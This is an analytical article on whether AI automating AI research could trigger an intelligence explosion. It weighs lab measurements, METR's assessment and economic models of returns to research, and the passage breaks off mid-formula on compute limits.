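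Full automation of AI research needs more than AL5 on a typical task, because it covers every task and the AI must cost no more than the people it replaces. At OpenAI in mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. These researchers were still doing their own jobs, so the spending came on top of their pay. We can't be certain from these figures what a full replacement would cost, but it would not necessarily be cheap.

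Even software that met both conditions might not improve itself for long, because each advance could take more effort than the last. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) says that a system makes a "recursive gain" if it helps to produce a successor that can achieve a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Sunehag calls the process recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue from each system to the next. By this standard, a laboratory with fully automated researchers would not have recursive self-improvement if each new generation had to work harder for the same improvement. Progress might still speed up for a while, since the laboratory could run more automated researchers.

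### Why work that is easy to check goes first

AI already does some parts of the cycle better than people. Anthropic tests each model it releases by asking it to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, as Anthropic points out, so these results don't mean that real training runs would become 52 times faster. The comparison with a skilled person is still fair, because the task is the same.

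The task has a clear goal and a score that the machine can compute itself, and both help in training and in use.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Every attempt therefore needs a score. Software tests supply one with almost no effort, but a score for the choice of a research direction might take a year to arrive and would also depend on much else that happened in that time. Sunehag adds that a system's work can pass every local test and still be poor as a whole, as when every passage of a story is well written but the story is not compelling.

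A reliable test also lets a system make up for a low success rate with many attempts. Suppose an agent finds a working solution 5 percent of the time. If it makes 60 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is about 95 percent, and the test will pick it out. Without a test, someone has to read all 60 candidates to find the three or so that work.

Difficulty for humans therefore doesn't predict very well which work AI will take over. Sunehag recounts OpenAI's September 2026 report that roughly 10,000 agents, exchanging 2.7 million messages over 88 hours, had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Few mathematicians could have hoped to find such a proof, but OpenAI released it with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Many researchers decide which of five promising experiments should get next month's computing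 budget, but there is no comparable way to check their choice.

Companies are trying to make more kinds of work possible to score. Sunehag cites a February 2026 report by Scale AI, a supplier of training data, that nearly half of its new model-training projects involved environments for reinforcement learning. Professionals help to write the tasks and the rules for judging attempts. It is unclear how far this can go, and the answer matters a lot because AI research is itself unusually easy to score in some respects. A developer can train a small model overnight and measure whether it predicts text better than the last one. But an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one, as happened to some extent with the agents' method for supervising stronger models.

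### Research judgement

Anthropic has tried to measure the less checkable part, using 129 moments from its researchers' real sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. All came from open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had made a choice that sent the work off course for a while. Various Claude models were given only what had happened before that choice and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

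Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Since every model faced the same moments, the rise is evidence of better judgement, unless the judge favors the style of newer Claude models.

Anthropic picked moments where the researcher went wrong to get the 64 percent, so the figure does not show that Claude usually chooses better than a researcher. In a second set of 127 moments where the human's next step was strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If these two rates held in ordinary research, the model would win half of all decisions only if the researcher went wrong in more than two thirds of them. If the researcher went wrong in one decision in ten, the model would win about 24 percent. This calculation is rough, because the 20 percent combines several models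 and most real decisions probably lie between the two extremes. A model with this record would be useful for a second opinion but a poor choice to run the project.

Anthropic thinks Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in its ability to choose goals.

### How much of the work AI does

A company can also measure how much of its own work AI does. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's AI research tasks on the AL scale. The jump to 26 percent between February and August 2026 comes from this index and refers to the share of work that Claude led, at AL4. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates. None of the measured areas had reached AL5.

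A rise that steep is probably real, but the exact figure should be treated with caution. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to do the rating, so any bias in how Claude rates Claude would affect the result. AI's share can also rise because the total amount of work grows. If people do 100 tasks and AI then adds 35 that it leads itself, AI leads 26 percent of the work without having taken over any existing task. Some of this happens at Anthropic. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years and that nobody would otherwise have done.

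Counts of code have the same problem. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, and in the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity.

Success rates are a more direct measure of what present systems can do. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Claude again judged the results. In one such session, it investigated an upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. It tried one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two or three days.

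OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. It counts hours spent on dead ends the same as hours that produce results.

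The interns need a good deal of supervision. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks and sessions whose outcome OpenAI's automatic classifier could not determine. Use of the agents had grown in every phase of research, but high-level planning made up a minimal part of what they wrote. They seem to be best at technical support. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

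Human attention is now scarce at Anthropic as well. A company report on its workforce, based on internal data and 17 employee interviews, found that by August the agents directed by individual employees were working six times as many hours as the employees. But the report also found that agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* One engineer, quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." The share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026.

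All these figures come from companies that sell the systems they are measuring. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who saw in Anthropic's account "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". But the companies also publish facts that weaken their case, such as the 20 percent result. The staff surveys are probably the least reliable of their figures. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and objected to its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

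### METR's assessment

The most informative outside evidence came in November from METR, which had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, investigating whether the company's models were improving faster than before and whether AI was the reason. METR examined training data, computing budgets and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and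 tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

If we simply divide up the increase, AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, so without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. The employees' own estimates of AI's effect were far higher. In informal Slack polls, they put their productivity with the newest internal model at up to 12 times what it would be without AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and making individual employees twelve times faster does not make the whole company twelve times faster.

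The 1.9 estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, where AI would be expected to advance fastest, so the gain in research skills that are harder to measure could be smaller.

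Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. In the same statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

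So the speed-up came mostly from people working with AI assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Several well-informed observers had expected less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's finding is strong evidence that AI can contribute substantially to AI research before it can do all of it. Whether a doubled pace of research leads to further acceleration depends on how much each gain in capability contributes to the next.

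### Whether language models are enough

Every system in these measurements is built around a language model. If such models can never learn to choose good research questions, the loop will need people to choose them until somebody invents a different kind of AI.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that a different kind is necessary. One of his arguments concerns the way a language model writes, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers, then an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability

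> (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 percent per token, the chance of having made no error is 37 percent after 100 tokens and less than one in 20,000 after 1,000. LeCun also objects that predicting text doesn't give a model a proper understanding of how the world responds to actions, which it would need to plan. In a 2022 paper he proposed an architecture with a separate world model that would predict the consequences of an action in abstract terms, without every detail. The system would choose actions by comparing their predicted results.

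The formula is correct, but its assumptions don't describe a research agent very well. An agent runs its code, sees an error message and tries again, so many mistakes are not final. The formula also leaves open how large *e* is and whether it will stay that large. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a human, and measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. According to Anthropic's account of these results, that length was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. If each model makes fatal errors at a constant rate during a task, that rate fell by a factor of about 180 between the two models. LeCun could fairly answer that the rate is still above zero and that these are software tasks with clear outcomes, but the original argument was supposed to show that long tasks were out of reach.

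François Chollet, the creator of the Keras programming library, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, since a developer can produce skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. He built a set of visual puzzles called ARC, each with a rule that the solver has to work out from a few examples. Language models did very badly on it for years, which supported his view that they mostly recombine solutions they have memorised. If so, they would be particularly badly suited to research, because it deals with things that are not yet in anyone's training data.

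In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent on the first version of ARC, and 88 percent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a genuine advance. He thought o3 differed from earlier language models by searching through possible lines of reasoning before answering. Later models did better, and his group has kept producing harder versions of the test. The dispute is now partly about what to call these systems. A language model that has gone through reinforcement learning, writes out long chains of reasoning, runs programs and works with other copies of itself is no longer just a predictor of text, but developers built such systems by adding to language models, without having to replace them.

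Chollet's point about efficiency still holds. Sunehag distinguishes "grasp", the performance a system can reach with a given amount of work, from "grind", success achieved through a great deal of work. A loop could rely on grind. If 10,000 agents find a better algorithm by trying almost everything, the algorithm is just as good as if a gifted researcher had seen it at once. But the search uses computing power, so the less grasp a system has, the more the loop depends on hardware.

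Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether present architectures could produce the judgement that Claude lacks. In one of its three scenarios, progress stalls until someone finds a successor to the transformer, the neural-network design behind all current frontier models. Its main reply is that good judgement may matter less than people think. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers mostly enlarge something, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude is good at. AI might also acquire this judgement later, as it did the ability to explain jokes.

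The first part of this reply is stronger because it doesn't require a forecast of what AI will learn. But it leaves open what happens when incremental improvements to one design run out. If LeCun is right, the next step would be a new architecture. Finding one would take a lot of engineering, which AI can already speed up, and a few decisions about where to look. This is why Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of taste as a possible bottleneck. If agents can help with only some parts of research, and the number of people making the remaining decisions stays the same, each additional agent helps less.

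## When the feedback accelerates and when it dies out

Suppose AI could do every part of AI research, including choosing the questions. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If the work needed for each improvement grows faster than the amount of research the improved machines can do, each generation will take longer than the one before to produce its successor, and if it grows more slowly, each will take less time.

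### Chalmers's premise and Thorstad's objections

Chalmers recognised in 2010 that the argument needs a further premise, which he called the proportionality thesis. It says that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true and people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than they are, that machine can design one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. The fiftieth machine would have 117 times human intelligence, though such a number may not be meaningful.

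Now suppose the gain halves each time. The first machine is 10 percent better than its designers, the second 5 percent better than the first, and the third 2.5 percent better than the second. Every machine can still design a better one, but none gets more than about 21 percent beyond human level.

The proportionality thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If every generation takes equally long, even the first sequence grows only exponentially. The growth rate rises only if each generation takes less time than the one before.

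Chalmers defended the thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was not enormously more intelligent than the average person yet helped to invent the computer, while most people invent nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), found this kind of evidence far too weak. A comparison between people can't show that the gains will continue over many generations of machines, after the easier discoveries have run out. Turing also worked at a time when the basic ideas of computing were still undiscovered.

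Thorstad's wider objection is that a singularity requires growth that is both extremely fast and long-lasting, and such a strong claim needs strong evidence. He gives several reasons to expect a slowdown: good ideas become harder to find, a shortage of one input can limit overall growth, and hardware has physical limits. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

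The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that continuing to double the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as evidence that industries from farming to semiconductors need ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady pace.

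But a feedback loop can continue even as research gets harder, because its workforce grows too. From 1971 to 2014, the last year in Bloom's chip data, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort went with roughly five doublings of the transistor count. If chips had done this research themselves, with twice the transistors doing twice the research, the workforce would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the research.

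Bloom's figures for the whole American economy suggest a far lower return, about a third of a doubling in productivity for each doubling of research effort. A feedback loop with returns that low would die out. The same study can therefore support either side, depending on whether AI research is more like chip design or the average industry.

### The condition for acceleration

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use a toy model to show how this feedback works. The amount of hardware is fixed, and at first it can run one AI, which writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs.

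Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need 3 months to write six papers, and four AIs need 4.5 months to write 18. The doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down even though the number of AIs keeps growing.

If the number of papers needed for each doubling of efficiency rises more gently, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, because the workforce grows faster than the research gets harder. If this continued forever, the times would add up to eight months, by which point efficiency would be infinite. At the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down, each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, so every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.

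Eth and Davidson express this with one number, the returns to research, *r*. It says how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *S* is software efficiency and *E* is all the research effort so far, then

> *S* = *E*ʳ (in suitable units)
>
> research effort per month is proportional to *S*

The second line is what makes this a loop, since better software lets the fixed hardware run more researchers. The change from one doubling time to the next follows in four steps:

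1. To double *S*, researchers must multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*).
2. The next doubling multiplies *E* by the same factor, but from a starting point that is already 2^(1/*r*) times higher. It therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work.
3. Twice as many researchers are now doing the work.
4. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

If *r* is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes one month.

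| *r* | Each doubling's length relative to the last | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) | Time to infinity in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 3.3 months | 53 months | never |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 10 months | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.63 months | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.25 months | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

In reality, *r* would have to fall as software approached the best that the hardware allows, and at that limit it would be zero.

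A loop that dies out can still be fast. With *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software doubles five times in about ten months, an improvement of about 30-fold. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the recent yearly gain in the best AI systems from software, hardware and spending combined, and it would start from AI that could already do all AI research. With *r* at 1.2, the same five doublings take about four months, so people inside such a company might find it hard to tell early on which case they were in.

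### Estimating the returns to research

Human research also has a value of *r*, which can be estimated before AI takes over the work. The method is to compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training efficiency | 1.4 |
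| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (finding the best use of limited resources) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image-recognition estimate comes from the best data, but its 5th to 95th percentile range is still 0.8 to 2.4. The last row is Eth and Davidson's own rough calculation. In the median class of algorithms, efficiency on large problems rose by 28 percent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates rose by about 7 percent a year. They say this result should be treated with particular caution.

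These fields don't include language models, the kind of AI most likely to do the research. Eth and Davidson report that in Epoch's preliminary analysis, *r* is at least as high for language models as for image recognition. In the toy model, better software lets the same hardware run more AIs, but the image-recognition study measured the computing power needed to train a model, not to run one. The researcher counts are also only a proxy for effort, since the average researcher may have become better or worse.

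Other gains could make *r* higher than these figures. Developers also improve models after the main training run, for instance by giving them tools, and such improvements multiply the gains from better training. New software can make an AI more capable as well as cheaper to run. Eth and Davidson think each of these might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and they estimate that *r* is between about 1 and 4.

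They then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical data come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. Some of the progress that seems due to researchers may have come from larger and more numerous experiments. Researchers also kept getting larger machines, on which nobody had yet found the easy improvements. With hardware fixed, both sources of progress would run out.

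With a range from 0.5 to 2, the feedback could either accelerate or die out. Eth and Davidson consider accelerating progress "at least decently likely" but say we can't be confident either way.

The formula itself is also uncertain. It assumes that each doubling of cumulative effort produces the same number of software doublings until software approaches its limits. Many technologies have followed a similar pattern. For example, the costs of solar panels and transistors fell by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubled. But those trends track production rather than research, and Eth and Davidson name the formula's assumption as one of the more likely sources of an error that would overturn their analysis. The assumption matters because a feedback loop would take software far beyond the range in which anyone has measured *r*.

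### Simulating the explosion

Even if *r* starts above 1, an intelligence explosion could end after a few doublings. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and the economist Thomas Houlden tried to work out how far it would go by adjusting the image-recognition estimate step by step.

| Adjustment | Resulting *r* |
|---|---|
| Start with image recognition | 1.4 |
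| Cheaper training also allows more capable AI: multiply by 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training: multiply by 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing: reduce by a quarter | 3 |
| Hardware no longer reaches new sizes with untouched easy gains: multiply by 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits: subtract 0.5 | 1.2 |

Only the starting value is a direct estimate of *r*. The factor of 2 for capability, for example, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Leaving out that factor and keeping the others in proportion lowers *r* to 0.6, and the loop dies out, while leaving out the correction for hardware size gives 2.1. The simulation allows for this uncertainty by drawing *r* from a wide range, 0.4 to 3.6, with equal chances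 for equal ratios. About 60 percent of the draws are above 1, which gives the paper's 60 percent chance of initial acceleration.

The model also doesn't assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, because they get in one another's way and share a fixed supply of compute for experiments. With the paper's median value, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 23 percent. Each doubling then takes 2^(0.3 × (1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last. When *r* is 1.2, this factor is 0.97 instead of 0.89, and when *r* is 0.7, it is 1.09 instead of 1.35. The dividing line is still *r* = 1, but progress speeds up or slows down much more gradually.

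Full automation would also give progress an initial boost. Forethought assumes that 30 equally capable AIs replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. By the model's median values, the extra researchers would speed up progress 2.8 times and their faster thinking would multiply that by 5.5, for a total of only about 15 times. Surveys of AI researchers gave estimates of 10 to 28 times. The simulation uses 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

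The most speculative estimate is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP, while a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching human learning would therefore make training about 10,000 times more efficient, though they allow for anything from 100 to a million times. They guess that better data and better learning algorithms could then take software another 4 to 10 powers of ten beyond the brain, for a total gain of 6 to 16 powers of ten. The largest documented gain they know of is a factor of 100 over three years, for GPT-2.

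In the simulation, *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches this limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. If the limit is 11 powers of ten away, that happens after efficiency has improved about 70-fold. Progress then stops accelerating, although much improvement is still to come.

After many runs with different values, Davidson and Houlden arrive at these probabilities.

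| Amount of AI progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent AI progress, so it takes six years of software progress to equal three years of total progress. The initial speed-up can achieve this without any later acceleration. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that speed, one year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of total progress. Making ten years of total progress in one year would usually require the feedback loop to accelerate as well. Davidson and Houlden don't expect progress to be 30 times faster unless someone finds a radically new approach to AI.

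They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. It treats improvement as smooth, so it can't represent research that gets stuck shortly after full automation or a discovery that changes the field. It also assumes that computing power stops growing, so it underestimates the pace of improvement if companies keep buying chips.

### The September 2026 estimate

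The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues uses the same measure. It cites central estimates of *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research, according to 董's article *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. If AI research were fully automated and returns stayed similar, AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

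In the simple model, software must improve about 130-fold before progress is ten times faster if *r* is 1.9, but a millionfold if *r* is 1.2. If the initial doubling time is six months, this takes about 1.6 years when *r* is 1.9 and about 4.1 years when it is 1.2. The paper's year and a half is therefore close to the simple model's result at the top of the range. An initial push from the added researchers would shorten both times.

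That push could be large. According to the article, one leading company's existing computers could run the millions of added researchers if AI as good as the best human researchers needed about as much computing power as current models. This is an estimate of labour rather than speed, because the limits on parallel work apply here too.

Much depends on the condition that returns stay similar. The historical estimates describe people working with ever more computing power, and Davidson and Houlden thought that fixed hardware and worsening returns would together cut *r* by more than half, which would take a starting value of 1.2 below 1. But they also made two upward adjustments. Applied proportionally, all their adjustments together would change 1.2 to about 1, the dividing line, and 1.9 to about 1.6.

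### Does the present loop sustain itself?

All these estimates concern AI that has taken over the whole of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the present loop, in which AI does part of the work, is already strong enough to accelerate by itself. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

> return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

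Each quantity is an elasticity. The first has the same role as *r*. The second measures how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves, and the third measures how much its AI improves when its algorithms get better.

To estimate the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues compare the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. So has research effort, since staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates, and therefore the return, is about 1. This method is valid only if progress in algorithms has been steady, because the ratio no longer equals the return after a sudden acceleration.

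The third comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across many models, doubling the training compute has gone with a rise of about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues treat doubling an algorithm's efficiency as equivalent to doubling the compute, so it should also add about 4.5 points. This gives an elasticity of about 6.5 in the form the condition uses. If new algorithms work well only on larger machines, the assumption fails and better algorithms alone would add fewer points.

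The index therefore rises by about the same number of points with every doubling, which is the pattern Thorstad noticed in chess. Linear gains on such a scale need not stop the loop, because the loop depends on how much extra research a gain in capability makes possible. If we rescaled the index to make its gains look exponential, the third quantity would rise, the second would fall by the same factor, and their product would be unchanged.

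There is almost no direct evidence on the second quantity, which is how much one more point on the index raises research productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be. With a return of 1 and an elasticity of 6.5, the product exceeds 1 if the second quantity is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

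They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between the two releases, in the staff poll of March 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent a point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

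### How far to trust the 9 percent

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Anthropic itself thought. It also describes the researchers' work, not the research that results. If someone writes the code for an experiment four times as fast but waits just as long for the computers to run it, the company does not learn four times as much.

Technical workers in a METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over 16 points, that would be only about 2 to 4 percent per point.

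The 15 percent threshold is at least as uncertain, and a reasonable change to one input can change whether the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold, for small models, to 10-fold, for all parts of the process combined. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7 percent, so the loop would already sustain itself at the same 9 percent. If efficiency grows only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18 percent.

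The effect of capability on research also seems to be rising. The 9 percent is an average, and a point gained today may be worth more than a point gained in early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The early models were hardly any use in research, so improving them changed little.

OpenAI's use of compute supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the company said that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Presumably OpenAI now finds the AI's work more valuable than before. But the extra AI labour also counts as research effort. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms are not keeping pace, the return to research has fallen and the threshold has risen.

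The effect of capability on research can also be estimated from spending. If a company divides its budget sensibly, this effect equals the share of its research budget spent on running AI, multiplied by a number that describes how well a more capable AI can replace additional copies. Estimates from 2023 put that number between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the threshold of about 0.15, the company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI, and possibly all of it. The estimates combine two separate studies and may not fit present systems, and companies don't publish the share they spend. Still, this method also suggests that the loop is below the threshold and getting stronger.

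A loop below the threshold still amplifies progress. At 9 percent, against a threshold of 15, it has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Suppose new staff and chips raise the growth of algorithmic efficiency by one unit. The better AI then adds another 0.6 units, which leads to a further 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5. At 0.8 of the threshold the total would be 5, and at 0.9 it would be 10. Progress can therefore become much faster before it is self-sustaining, but it still depends on the growth of staff and chips. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before is compatible with a loop of this kind.

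### Why acceleration may come in spurts

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a long explosion, because the three quantities can change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others, which would produce what they call a growth spurt.

Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI makes that process twice as efficient, the total cost falls by a quarter. If it makes the process 100 times as efficient, the total is still just over half the original. However quickly AI improves the first process, the total cannot fall below half until something improves the second.

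A single process can also reach its own limit. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's rated speed, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Better learning algorithms can bring larger gains, since some have improved by several powers of ten.

An early spurt is likely because AI is best at work with a quick and reliable test, such as making existing code run faster. Some of that work has limited room for improvement. A new architecture could bring much larger gains but takes longer to evaluate. Informal experience also suggests that agents working alone on an optimisation problem soon run out of improvements they can find. The feedback could still continue if each spurt produced AI that was better at harder research, such as finding new architectures.

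## Computing power for experiments and training

Suppose a company automates all its AI research and can run as many AI researchers as it likes, but never gets another chip. The researchers might propose thousands of changes a day to the way the company trains its models. Most would be useless, and the usual way to find the good ones is to train models with them and compare the results, which takes chips. To benefit from the good ones, the company then has to train a new model, which also takes chips. A shortage of chips for either experiments or training could stop progress from accelerating, even if the returns to research are otherwise high enough for it to accelerate.

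No company could run unlimited AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, because the researchers need chips too. But assuming that one could gives an upper limit on what extra researchers could achieve.

### How companies use their research compute

Leading AI companies use most of their research compute for work that never directly reaches a product. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI combined reports of OpenAI's total compute spending with its own estimates of the cost of final training runs, which produce the released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of this, or 10 percent, went to final runs. The other 90 percent paid for experiments, basic research and synthetic data (training material generated by AI systems), so experiments alone took somewhat less than 90 percent.

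The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI, even though companies that follow the leaders can copy what has already worked. Experiments take a large share of compute even in AI 2027's scenario, where automated research soon produces AI far beyond human ability. In its *Compute Forecast*, the leading company uses 35 percent of its compute for experiments and only 5 to 10 percent to run its AI researchers.

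These budgets show that companies find experiments worth the price while good researchers are scarce. They don't prove that experiments would slow an automated company. If researchers became abundant and chips did not, any slowdown would depend on how well research labour could replace computing power for experiments.

### A ceiling on the speed of progress

Economists often describe how one input replaces another with the constant-elasticity formula:

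> *Y* = (*aL*ᵖ + (1 − *a*)*K*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *L* is research labour and *K* is compute for experiments. All three equal 1 at the start. The weight *a* is the importance of labour relative to compute, and *p* measures how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *p*).

If *p* is negative, the formula puts a ceiling on the pace of progress, however many researchers the company adds:

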